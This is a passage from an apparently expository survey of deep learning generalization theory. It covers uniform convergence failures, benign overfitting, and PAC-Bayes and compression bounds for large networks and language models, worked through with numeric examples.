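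By that standard no measure beat a coin flip. For every measure, there was some change of settings for which it always predicted the wrong direction. Looking at one hyperparameter at a time gave a more varied picture:

- Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set.
- All had trouble with changes of width and depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures got most of them right.
- Norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate, despite their poor overall record.

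Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine to explain why a valid bound can still predict risk poorly. The classifier's risk has an upper bound proportional to the norm of its trained weights. Multiplying those weights by ten after training makes the norm ten times as large but leaves every classification unchanged, so the norm cannot cause the risk. The norm is a side effect of training and tracks the risk only while the training procedure stays the same.

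One odd combination of settings is enough to fail a worst-case test, but later work also found the measures unstable. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) scores the fragility of measures on two image datasets and three network designs. The number of parameters, which training cannot change, scores 0, while a PAC-Bayes measure based on flatness scores about 0.5. So the kind of measure that did best in the study by Jiang and colleagues is among the more fragile.

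### Newer bounds for shallow networks

Some recent bounds are below 1 for networks with a single hidden layer. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, measure how far training has moved the hidden weights, unit by unit. For a network with m hidden units and one output, let wⱼ be the input weights of unit j, wⱼ⁰ their initial values and vⱼ the unit's output weight. Their measure is

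κ = |v₁| ‖w₁ − w₁⁰‖ + … + |v_m| ‖w_m − w_m⁰‖

Earlier bounds of this kind used the product of the total movement of all the hidden weights and the norm of the output weights. That product is never smaller than κ and can be much larger. Suppose the network has 2¹⁸ hidden units, each with an output weight of 1/512, and training moves the hidden weights of only one unit, by a distance of 1. The product is 1, but κ is about 0.002, because that unit has little influence on the output.

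The bound on the gap has a term of order κR/√n and another for the initial network, which arises because the class allows new output weights for the initial hidden units. The bound depends on the width only logarithmically. The proof assumes a Lipschitz activation function and a bounded, Lipschitz loss. For ReLU networks with one output, Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of the class that matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor, so a sharper analysis of the same class could not improve the upper bound much.

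They calculated the full bound, with all its constants, for networks trained to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST (13,007 images) or aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). The bound stayed below 1 at every width, up to 2¹⁸ hidden units and more than 260 million weights for MNIST. None of the seven earlier bounds in the comparison stayed below 1 at every width, and neither did a bound based on the usual path norm, measured from zero.

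This bound is below 1 for a heavily overparameterised network, which the classical formulas cannot achieve, but the conditions were favourable. Both tasks have two classes that are easy to tell apart, and training stopped once the error was below 0.1 or after a fixed number of passes through the data. Longer training might have moved the weights further and raised κ. A test set would also give a much stronger guarantee, since setting aside 2,000 of the MNIST images would give the error to within 0.03.

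### Newer bounds for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a sequence of items, such as words. For each item, a mechanism called attention computes how much weight to give every other item. A layer's parameters therefore act on combinations of items that change with the input, which complicates the covering argument.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, use offset Rademacher complexity. This subtracts a multiple of f(x)² from the correlation with the random signs, so functions with large values gain less from fitting the signs. Like the local version described earlier, it can give a rate of 1/n instead of 1/√n, but without a separate assumption about the variance of the loss. Writing N(u) for the covering number at scale u and Λ for the Lipschitz constant of the excess loss, their general bound on the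 expected excess risk over the best possible predictor has the form

(C/n)(1 + ln N(u)) + 8Λu + approximation error

where C depends on the sizes of the weights and the target function. It assumes that training finds the exact minimiser of the training loss, that the weight matrices have bounded norms, and that the inputs are bounded. Later theorems relax the last condition to allow inputs with occasional very large values.

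They then bound ln N(u) in two ways. If the weight matrices have low rank, ln N(u) is proportional to the sum of their ranks and grows only logarithmically as u shrinks, so setting u = 1/n gives a rate of 1/n, apart from a logarithm. The second bound assumes a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the weights and does not depend on the length of the sequence, but its 1/n rate is doubtful. It relies on a lemma that bounds ln N(u) by a constant divided by u², and putting that into the general bound gives a best rate of n^(−1/3), which is slower than 1/√n. The published theorem uses the logarithm of the lemma's bound instead.

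Li and colleagues do not evaluate either version on a trained transformer. Evaluating the low-rank bound would require values for constants that the theorem does not specify, as well as weight matrices of genuinely low rank.

He and Xing (2026), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, study a much narrower problem, namely how trainable positional encodings change the Rademacher complexity of a one-layer transformer. These encodings are numbers added to each item to mark its place in the sequence. The transformer receives a prompt containing t solved examples of a linear regression problem, followed by a new input, and must predict the output for that input. Each prompt has a different regression rule, so the network has to infer the rule from the examples. The inputs are Gaussian and the outputs have no noise.

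With n training prompts of length t and k measurements per input, the bound without positional encodings shrinks roughly like 1/√(nt), so both more prompts and longer prompts tighten it. Positional encodings add a term of order √(k/n), which does not shrink as prompts get longer. The order of the examples is irrelevant in linear regression, so the encodings add flexibility but no useful information. The derivation assumes that the encodings change the network's effective regression weights by at most a fixed amount, and that similar regression weights can only come from similar network weights. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with large networks, where many different weight settings can compute the same function.

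In simulations by He and Xing, transformers with trainable positional encodings had consistently larger gaps than those without, as the bound predicts. He and Xing did not compare the measured gaps with a numerical value of the bound.

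## Whether any uniform convergence bound can explain a trained network

The norm-based bounds cover every network whose weights are small enough, but training returns only some of those networks. A bound might therefore be loose only because researchers have not yet described precisely enough which networks training returns. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this possibility by restricting the class to the predictors that the algorithm outputs.

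### The smallest class a bound can use

Fix a distribution D, a sample size n and a learning algorithm, including its starting weights and the order in which it takes the examples. Write h_S for the predictor it returns on the sample S. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ can ignore some samples. So let T be a collection of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ, and let H_T contain only the predictors h_S for samples S in T. Uniform convergence over this class limits the largest value of

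|L(h) − L̂_S(h)| over all h in H_T and all S in T

Nagarajan and Kolter take the smallest bound that any choice of T can give. No two-sided uniform convergence bound for this algorithm and distribution can be lower, because a smaller class would leave out predictors that the algorithm returns. Computing this bound would require knowing the distribution D, so it is useful only for showing how tight other bounds could be.

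The collection T has to be the same for every predictor, so it cannot leave out each predictor's own misleading samples.

### A linear classifier that absorbs noise

Nagarajan and Kolter's main example is a linear classifier. Suppose there are n = 10,000 training examples, and each input has a few signal coordinates and k = 10 million noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part of the input is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so the signal alone determines the label. The noise part b consists of k Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 32/k, independent of each other and of the label. Its squared length is almost exactly 32, and the noise parts of any two examples are almost perpendicular.

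The weights start at zero. One gradient step of size 1 adds y times the input for each training example, which gives

signal weights: 2nu

noise weights: y₁b₁ + … + yₙbₙ

The classifier is right when the label times the score is positive. The signal weights always contribute 2nu · 2u = 4 to this product. The contribution of the noise weights depends on the example:

| Example | Signal | Noise | Total |
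|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The noise in a new example is nearly perpendicular to all the noise vectors in the weights. It contributes a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(n/k), or about 1.0, so the classifier errs on about four new examples in 100,000. A training example's own noise vector is part of the weights, so its noise contributes its squared length, 32. Negating that example's noise changes the contribution to −32.

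Let S̄ be the sample S with the noise of every example negated and the labels unchanged. The noise is symmetric around zero, so S̄ is exactly as likely as S. Take δ = 0.05 and let T be any collection of samples with probability at least 0.95. S and S̄ each lie in T with probability at least 0.95, so both do with probability at least 0.90. For almost every such S, the classifier h_S has a true risk of about 0.00004 but misclassifies all 10,000 examples in S̄. Since h_S is in H_T and S̄ is in T, the bound must be at least 1 − 0.00004.

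Leaving S̄ out of T would not help. Every sample is the mirror image of another, so to exclude all the bad pairs, T would have to drop one sample from each, which is half of the total probability. The general theorem allows any δ up to 1/4. For any ε, if k is large enough compared with n, the generalisation gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, but the tightest two-sided bound is at least 1 − ε.

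The margin bound for linear scores also fails here. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length about √32, and nearly all the training margins are above 32, so 2BR/(γ√n) is about 2.1. The weight vector's length grows like √n even though the labels contain no errors, because each new example adds its own noise to the weights.

Setting the noise weights to zero would leave a classifier with few parameters, zero risk and a very good bound. But Nagarajan and Kolter point out that this would not fully explain why the original classifier works, and that uniform convergence cannot extend the bound to it.

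### Two spheres

The other main example has no separate noise coordinates, and its inputs have 1,000 dimensions, fewer than the number of training examples. One class is uniform on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, using stochastic gradient descent and the same stopping rule as in their MNIST experiments. The test error fell roughly like 1/√n.

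To build the bad sample, they moved every training point along its ray to the other sphere and switched its label. Because both classes are uniform on their spheres, this sample has the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified all of it, even with about 60,000 points, although it had not been trained to do so. The rest of the argument is the same as for the linear classifier.

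Each moved point is only 0.1 from its training point, whereas two independent points are typically at least 1.4 apart. In the paper's plots, the boundary bends around each training point enough to mislabel the nearby point on the other sphere. A new input almost never lands that close to a training point, and elsewhere the boundary usually runs between the spheres.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general behave this way. They suggest that training finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale, which is why the network generalises, but has tiny irregularities near the training data, which make uniform convergence fail.

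### How far the result reaches

Nagarajan and Kolter prove that uniform convergence fails for the linear classifier and for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations. For the ReLU network, they checked the key step by experiment. The data are artificial in all three cases, and in the linear example the distribution changes with n, since the signal weakens and the number of noise coordinates grows. They add that uniform convergence might still work for gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. The theorem applies only to two-sided bounds.

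Later accounts often drop these conditions. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) cites Nagarajan and Kolter as arguing that uniform convergence is insufficient for deep learning. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) goes further and credits them with a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise noise. That reason is closer to the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the bound fails even when every classifier in the class has a true risk near zero. Their theorem also does not rule out Lei and Xie's bounds, which are below 1 for some very wide networks with one hidden layer.

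Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, also read the result broadly, as a strong argument that no method based on uniform convergence is likely to explain generalisation. They use algorithmic stability instead, proposing that gradient descent is stable when the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. They illustrate this with a linear model that has six weights and learns from four examples. Each example has one feature of its own and one that all the examples share. The average gradient is four times as strong on the shared feature, so training from zero gives that feature a weight of 0.8 and each private feature a weight of 0.2. For a fifth example with target −1, the model predicts −0.8. Without the shared feature, the model still fits the four training examples exactly but predicts 0 for the fifth.

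In experiments with several common networks, gradients agreed much more on real image datasets than on random ones. This would explain why the same network generalises on one dataset and memorises another, but no guarantee of stability can hold for every dataset.

### Why the argument does not reach one-sided bounds

In Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, the error on the bad sample is much higher than the true risk, which is harmless because it overstates the risk. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, explain why the argument cannot show that one-sided uniform convergence fails. Let T contain only the samples on which the algorithm returns a predictor with true risk at most ε, and let H_T be the set of those predictors. Every h in H_T then has L(h) − L̂_S(h) ≤ ε on every sample S, because L(h) ≤ ε and L̂_S(h) ≥ 0.

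This does not yet give a useful bound, because showing that T has probability at least 1 − δ requires already knowing that the algorithm generalises. The one-sided bound would then follow from good generalisation and could not explain it. A useful one-sided argument would have to start from some other property of the class.

The standard tools do not provide a one-sided bound tighter than the two-sided one. Symmetrisation gives the same bound, 2 Rad(F), for both directions of the gap. In the linear example, on at least 95% of samples the class contains a classifier with training error near 1 and true risk near 0. Rad(F) must therefore be at least about 0.47, close to its maximum of 0.5 for the 0–1 loss. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the existing PAC-Bayes bounds, although usually stated as one-sided, are also at least as large as the two-sided bound.

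### Benign overfitting

Zhou and colleagues studied the same question in a regression problem where a predictor fits noisy labels exactly. Fitting the noise along with the pattern would normally raise the predictor's true risk. Statisticians call the overfitting benign if the true risk still approaches the lowest possible value as n grows.

Suppose a clinic predicts a number y from a vector x of ten useful measurements, each with variance 1, and a very large number of junk measurements. The true relationship is y = w*·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², where w* uses only the useful measurements. Because of the noise, no predictor can have an expected squared error below σ². The junk measurements have a total variance of λ, spread so thinly that the junk parts of any two records are nearly perpendicular.

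Many weight vectors fit all n labels exactly. Gradient descent started at zero finds the one with the smallest norm, ŵ, which works as follows:

- On the useful measurements, its weights are those of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of λ times the squared norm.
- Each record's junk part points in a direction of its own. The weights in that direction absorb whatever the useful measurements leave unexplained, including the noise.
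- The junk part of a new record is perpendicular to all those directions, so the absorbed noise has almost no effect on its prediction.

With n = 10,000, λ = 100, σ² = 1 and a w* of length 1, the true risk of ŵ is about 1.001, even though ŵ fits the 10,000 noisy labels exactly.

This requires far more measurements per record than records. Zhou and colleagues calculated the expected risk of the best predictor that fits all the labels, chosen with full knowledge of D. For n records and Gaussian inputs with p measurements each, it is σ²(p − 1)/(p − 1 − n). With 10,000 records, this is about 2σ² for 20,000 measurements and 1.01σ² for a million.

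Uniform convergence fails in this problem too. Zhou and colleagues first considered the class of all weight vectors no longer than ŵ, and proved that the largest two-sided gap in the class grows without limit as n grows. They then used Nagarajan and Kolter's smallest class, and negated the junk measurements to get a mirror-image sample. A predictor trained on the mirror image fits each record's noise with the wrong sign for the original record, so its errors on the original sample are twice the noise. Its squared error there is 4σ², while its true risk is σ². The two-sided bound is therefore at least 3σ², which is too large to prove that the risk approaches σ². The bound fails in the same way for many other methods of choosing a predictor that fits the data exactly, such as minimising the sum of the absolute weights.

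### A one-sided failure

Zhou and colleagues expected the one-sided gap over the whole norm ball to grow without limit as well, but did not prove it. Ebtekar and colleagues proved it in September 2026. They start with a direction among the useful measurements and add a combination of junk measurements that partly cancels its values on the training records. The cancellation does not carry over to new records, so predictions along this combined direction vary less on the training sample than on new data.

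In the example with 10,000 records, the difference in variance is about 0.095 for a weight change of length 1. The norm of ŵ is about 10, so the norm ball contains vectors about 9 away from w* in this direction. Their true risk exceeds their training error by about 0.095 × 9², or nearly 8, while the risk of ŵ is 1.001. A one-sided bound over the norm ball therefore cannot explain why ŵ works. This result does not extend to the smallest class, for which Ebtekar and colleagues note that one-sided failure is impossible.

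### Restricting the class to predictors with zero training error

The vector that causes the one-sided failure has a training error of about 36, so no one would choose it over ŵ, whose training error is zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore require uniform convergence only over predictors that have zero training error and a norm of at most B. This class depends on the sample, but the older bound by Blumer and colleagues for rules with zero training error has the same form.

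They proved that, among predictors that fit the data exactly and are up to α times as long as ŵ, the worst true risk approaches α²σ² as n grows, in the limit of infinitely many junk measurements. Any such predictor at most 10% longer than ŵ therefore has a risk of at most about 1.21σ². This is useful because training rarely finds the exact minimum-norm vector. The exact fit and the norm limit are both necessary. The norm ball also contains short vectors that don't fit the data exactly and have large gaps between training error and true risk. Without the norm limit, a predictor can fit the sample exactly and be arbitrarily wrong in directions that the sample does not cover.

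The proof needs very precise constants. A bound of 2σ² would not show that the risk approaches σ², and the best earlier bound of this kind had a factor of up to 200,000 ln³ n. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved a version for linear regression with any Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every w that fits the data exactly and has norm at most B satisfies

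L(w) ≤ (1 + γ) B² E‖x‖² / n

where γ goes to zero as n grows. Apart from γ, this is the square of the familiar BR/√n. In the clinic's example, B² is 100.9 and E‖x‖² is 110, so the main term is 1.11, against a true risk of 1.001.

They then derived general conditions for benign overfitting, which slightly extend earlier ones by Peter Bartlett and colleagues. Split the directions of the input into a main group and a remainder. The risk of ŵ approaches σ² if

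- the number of main directions is small compared with n,
- ‖w*‖² times the total variance of the remainder is small compared with n, and
- the remainder spreads its variance over many more than n directions.

The number of directions in the last condition is the square of the total variance, divided by the sum of the squared variances. This number equals d when there are d directions of equal variance. In the example, the main directions are the ten useful measurements and the remainder is the junk.

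The same theorem works with other ways of measuring the size of w, and gives conditions under which the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights also overfits benignly. But the proof depends on Gaussian inputs and has large constants. With the largest value the proof allows for one of them, the sharper version of the bound applies to the clinic's problem only from about 104,000 records. Koehler and colleagues expect similar bounds to hold much more widely, but nobody has yet proved one for neural networks with constants this sharp.

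A related theorem by Bartlett and Philip Long shows that no tight bound on the excess risk in this kind of problem can depend only on the trained predictor and the sample size. Koehler and colleagues reply that the theorem rules out only bounds that cannot use the fact that the training error is zero, and their bound uses it.

### Bounding a nearby predictor instead

Another reply keeps ordinary uniform convergence but applies it to a different predictor. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, choose a surrogate g that is close to the trained predictor ĥ and easier to control, and write

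L(ĥ) = L(g) + ( L(ĥ) − L(g) )

Uniform convergence bounds L(g), and a separate argument bounds the difference between L(ŵ) and L(g). In the regression problem, g is the minimum-norm vector fitted to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Since w* fits those labels perfectly, bounds for problems with a perfect predictor apply to g. The vector ŵ − g is the minimum-norm vector that fits the noise alone, and its effect on new predictions is small under conditions like those for benign overfitting. The clinic can't compute g because it doesn't know the noise, but the proof only requires that g exists.

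The hard part is then to show that the two predictors have nearly the same risk, which uniform convergence does not do. The regression problem has an explicit formula for ŵ. Networks have no such formula, and Nagarajan and Kolter describe extending a bound from a modified network to the original as highly non-trivial. Koehler and colleagues add that the surrogate argument does not show that a low norm is what matters, and does not cover predictors whose norm is slightly larger than that of ŵ.

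### Sets of weights that depend on the data

Nagarajan and Kolter's argument works because the class has to contain the predictors for all typical samples, including the one trained on the mirror image. A class that contains only the weights visited during training on the actual sample avoids this problem. Leroux and colleagues survey bounds of this type. For a loss between 0 and 1, most have roughly the form

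largest gap ≤ √( (complexity of the set + dependence on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n )

The complexity term describes the geometry of the training path. Some versions use a covering number, or a fractal dimension that measures how fast the covering number grows at finer scales. Others take the shortest network of links connecting the visited weight vectors, raise the length of each link to a power α, and add up the results. Tightly clustered vectors add little to this sum. Another measure, positive magnitude, is roughly the number of points that can be told apart at a given resolution.

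The dependence term is a penalty for choosing the set after seeing the data. One version, the total mutual information, bounds how much information the path can contain about the sample.

Suppose the path has 5,000 weight vectors and n = 50,000. With α = 0, the sum counts the links, and a bound by Rayna Andreeva and colleagues gives 0.064 at δ = 0.05 if the information term is zero, so the geometry adds very little to the bound. But the bound reaches 1 when the information term is about 14,500 bits, which is less than a third of a bit per training example. A network that has memorised random labels for ten classes has a gap of 0.9, so its information term must be at least 11,600 bits. The information term therefore has to account for nearly all the difference between memorising and generalising, and Leroux and colleagues describe that term as essentially intractable for the optimisers used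 on deep networks.

Recent bounds by Mario Tuci and colleagues replace the information term with a stability constant, which limits how much the visited set changes when some training examples change. The bounds are proportional to the cube root of this constant. With the same 5,000 vectors and a constant as small as 1/n, they limit the expected gap to about 0.34. The proof assumes that the training path is stable, which, like ordinary uniform stability, is hard to establish for networks.

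### No bound is tight for every algorithm and distribution

All these replies add assumptions about the data or the algorithm. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that some such assumption is necessary, whether or not a bound uses uniform convergence. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every algorithm and every distribution.

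If the class is rich enough, a bound computed only from the class, the training set and the trained predictor cannot be accurate for every learning algorithm. Suppose the class shatters 100,000 inputs, D is uniform over them, and the correct labelling is a random member of the class. A sample of 50,000 leaves at least half of the inputs unseen. One algorithm happens to prefer the correct labelling and returns it, so its true risk is 0. Another picks at random among the labellings that fit the sample, and its risk is typically 1/4 or more. The sample and the predictor have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no formula computed from them can distinguish the two algorithms. Any estimate of the risk is therefore off by about 1/8 or more for at least one of them.

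Gastpar and colleagues construct a set of algorithm and distribution pairs for which, if the VC dimension d is at least 2n, any estimate of the risk is wrong by nearly 1/8 or more on about half of the pairs. They argue that this result covers VC and Rademacher bounds, as well as many based on norms or sharpness, when applied to large networks. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute how far the framework applies to published bounds.

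A bound that also takes the algorithm into account can do better. For an algorithm that always returns the same predictor, the training error is an excellent estimate of the risk. But Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how well its risk can be estimated. Suppose an input is a list of d numbers from 0 to 10, and the label is a weighted sum of them in arithmetic where 11 counts as 0. Any two different rules disagree on 10/11 of all inputs. With fewer than d examples, several rules fit the sample, and an algorithm can learn only by favouring some of them. If the correct rule is a favoured one, the algorithm can find it and have zero risk. If not, a favoured rule may still fit the sample, and the algorithm then returns a rule with zero training error and a risk of 10/11.

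For such algorithms, no estimate computed from the sample and the algorithm comes within 0.45 of the true risk more than about 60% of the time. Choosing between 0 and 10/11 by coin toss comes that close 50% of the time. When there are only two symbols, these rules are called parities. Neural networks can represent parities, and researchers have designed networks that provably learn some of them by stochastic gradient descent.

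Both theorems concern only estimates made from the training set, so they do not apply to estimates from fresh test examples. Neither theorem rules out a bound that is tight for a particular network on a particular dataset. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised models state which distributions or algorithms it is meant for. They concede that one could also regard uniform tightness as unimportant, since developers can check whether a bound is tight on a given trained model.

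### Measuring regions of weight space

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory does not rely on uniform convergence. It replaces the number of weights p with a measure of how much of weight space performs almost as well as the best setting. Let V(ε) be the probability that randomly chosen weights have an expected loss within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. If every weight has its own separate effect, λ is p/2.

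Networks are different because many weight settings compute the same function. Suppose two weights a and b are each uniform between −1 and 1. If the excess loss is a² + b², it is below 0.0001 for only about 0.008% of settings, and λ is 1. If the model uses only the product ab and the excess loss is a²b², it is below 0.0001 for 5.6% of settings, and λ is 1/2, because the loss is at its minimum whenever either weight is zero.

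Watanabe proved results for Bayesian learners, which average the predictions of all weight settings, favoring those that fit the data better. When some setting describes the data perfectly, the expected excess log loss is about λ/n for large n. A network with many weights but a small λ can therefore learn from relatively few examples. Applying this to ordinary training requires an argument that stochastic gradient descent behaves similarly, and λ depends on the unknown data distribution.

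Joar Skalse objected in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory does not explain why networks generalise, because it does not show that the functions networks favour are the ones that occur in real problems. The shifted classes described earlier illustrate this problem. If we reverse both a network's answers and the correct labels wherever some fixed classifier outputs 1, λ does not change, so it gives no reason to prefer the original network to the reversed one.

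## Computing a useful guarantee for a large trained model

The theorems of Gastpar and colleagues still allow a bound to be tight for a particular network on a particular dataset. Most bounds that give useful numbers for large networks start from the ordinary union bound but divide the failure probability δ differently among the predictors.

### Unequal shares of δ

Before seeing any data, give each predictor h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. The class may be infinite, as long as one can list its members. For a single predictor, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that L(h) exceeds L̂(h) by more than ε to exp(−2nε²). Set this equal to δP(h), instead of an equal share of δ, and solve for ε. The failure probabilities then add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every h in the class satisfies

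L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

P is usually called a prior. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that any prior gives a valid bound, even one unrelated to how the model was trained. A poorly chosen prior only makes the bound loose.

Suppose the clinic's doctors favour one of their million rules and give it a weight of 0.01, spreading the other 0.99 evenly across the rest. With 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the margin for the favoured rule falls from 0.029 to 0.019, while the margin for the others is still 0.029 to three decimal places.

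The bound can be useful even for a class where uniform convergence fails, because the margin differs between predictors. Suppose each input to the class that memorises finite sets is a 32-bit number. A predictor that stores ten inputs takes about 320 bits to write down, so we can give it a weight of about 2⁻³²⁰, and its margin at n = 10,000 is 0.11. The predictor that has memorised the whole sample has a margin of 3.3.

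### Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik's structural risk minimisation applies the same idea to whole classes. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, describe a version that uses a list of classes of finite capacity, each with an equal share of δ. Uniform convergence gives a margin for each class. The procedure returns the predictor that minimises its training error plus the margin of the first class on the list that contains it.

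Suppose the clinic lists linear rules on two measurements (d = 3), linear rules on ten measurements (d = 11) and quadratic rules on ten (d = 66). With 10,000 photographs, the VC inequality gives margins of 0.17, 0.28 and 0.60. The clinic therefore chooses a quadratic rule only if its training error is at least 0.32 below that of the best linear rule on ten measurements. With a million photographs, an improvement of 0.04 is enough.

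### Describing a predictor in bits

A file format for predictors also defines a prior. Let C(h) be the number of bits in the file for h. If no file is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−C(h)) over all predictors is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. So P(h) = 2^(−C(h)) is a valid prior, and ln(1/P(h)) is C(h) ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. For other formats, Wilson adds 2 ln C(h) to account for recording the file's length.

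Suppose a network trained on 1.2 million images fits into 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. With δ = 0.05, its margin is

√( (100,000 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 2,400,000 ) ≈ 0.17

In general the margin reaches 1 at 2.9 bits per training example.

The program that reads the file can contain anything fixed before the training data are seen, such as the network's design, its random starting weights or a large pretrained model. The file needs to contain only what the training data determined. Wilson's recipe is to train with any optimiser, measure the training error and the file size, and substitute both into the formula. The training error must be that of the predictor the file reproduces, so a developer who rounds the weights has to measure it after rounding.

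The formula correctly gives no useful guarantee for a network that has memorised coin-toss labels. Running the network on the n inputs recovers the labels, so no format fixed in advance can describe such networks in fewer than n bits on average. With n bits, the margin is 0.59, just above the true gap of 0.5.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the single predictor with a distribution Q over predictors, chosen after seeing the data. The name for Q is the posterior. To classify a photograph, the clinic draws a predictor at random from Q and uses its answer. Write L(Q) and L̂(Q) for the averages of the true risk and the training error over these draws. A standard version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

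L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h is drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P, and grows as Q concentrates on predictors to which P gave little weight. If Q puts all its weight on a single predictor h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound becomes the weighted union bound with a slightly larger logarithm.

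Spreading Q out makes the bound smaller. If 10,000 of the clinic's million rules do equally well on the sample, a Q spread evenly over them has a divergence of ln(100), or 4.6, compared with 13.8 for a Q on a single rule.

For a neural network, P and Q are often Gaussian distributions over the weights. If both have standard deviation σ for every weight, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Suppose training on 1.2 million images moves each of a million weights by 0.05 from the centre of P. The margin is 0.23 for σ = 0.1 and 0.11 for σ = 0.2. More noise gives a smaller margin but usually a higher training error, so the bound works best for networks whose training error hardly changes when noise is added to their weights.

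The centre of P matters as much as the noise. Centring P on the starting weights usually gives a tighter bound than centring it on zero, and centring it on a pretrained model can be better still. A developer can also choose P by training on part of the data, then compute the bound using the rest.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) shows how much the prior matters when data are scarce. The predictor is the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash with a prompt asking whether a comment is hate speech, and only the prompt varies. The prior weight of a prompt is the probability that a language model assigns to its text. When that model was first given a sentence saying that the text was for hate speech detection, the search found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", with a log-probability of −17.4. Without that sentence, the search found a prompt with a log-probability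 of −44.5. For 160 examples and δ = 0.1, the weighted union bound gives a margin of 0.25 with the sentence and 0.38 without it. The paper's reported bounds, which come from a different inequality, are 0.468 and 0.882, and the test errors are 0.112 and 0.149.

The inequality itself can also be tighter. For two error rates a and b, let kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Under the sharper theorem, kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) is at most (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n, and solving numerically for L(Q) gives the bound. For the network that fits into 100,000 bits, this lowers the bound from 0.27 to 0.23 if the training error is 0.10, and from 0.17 to 0.056 if the training error is zero.

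### The first useful numbers

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed the first error bounds below 100% for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained a network of about 470,000 weights on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then searched for the Gaussian distribution Q over the weights that minimised a PAC-Bayes bound. The bound on the classification error was 16%, and the test error was about 3%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was above 100%. These bounds apply to the network with random noise in its weights and don't guarantee anything about the network before the noise was added.

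In 2019, Wenda Zhou and colleagues used compression to bound the error of an ImageNet network at 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues lowered the bound to 93.5% in 2022 by training only a small number of random combinations of the weights and rounding the result. Their bound for CIFAR-10 was 58%, or 35% when the compressed file had to describe only the change from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Both groups bounded the classification error of the compressed network.

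In 2024 Lotfi's group bounded the log loss of language models, which is the number of bits needed to encode the next token using the model's predictions. Log loss has no upper limit, so they gave it one by mixing the predictions with a uniform guess. For a compressed model the size of GPT-2, the bound was 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 bits for guessing evenly among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. A second paper counted each token as an example instead of each document, which gives far more examples, and extended the bounds to the larger LLaMA 2 models. Because tokens in a text depend on each other, its theorem bounds the average loss on newly sampled next tokens, given contexts from the training text. This is a weaker guarantee than one about new documents.

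### A bound for unmodified networks

All of these bounds apply to altered networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) aims to bound the classification error of unaltered networks. The method divides the space of images into 200 regions, counts the training images in each region, and computes a margin from the counts. For 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 645 million weights, the bounds are between 30% and 56%. For one large vision transformer with a test error of 20%, the best bound is 30%.

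The theorem cannot be right as stated. The margin does not depend on the network, and with the paper's simplest partition it is 36.65 points for all 30 networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with random labels to a training error of 4.8%. Relabelling the images does not change how many fall in each region, so the theorem would bound this network's true error at about 41.5%, but the network is wrong on 99.9% of new images. The proof conditions on the trained network and then treats the training examples in each region as fresh independent draws. This is valid for a network fixed in advance, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.1 points, but not for one fitted to those examples.

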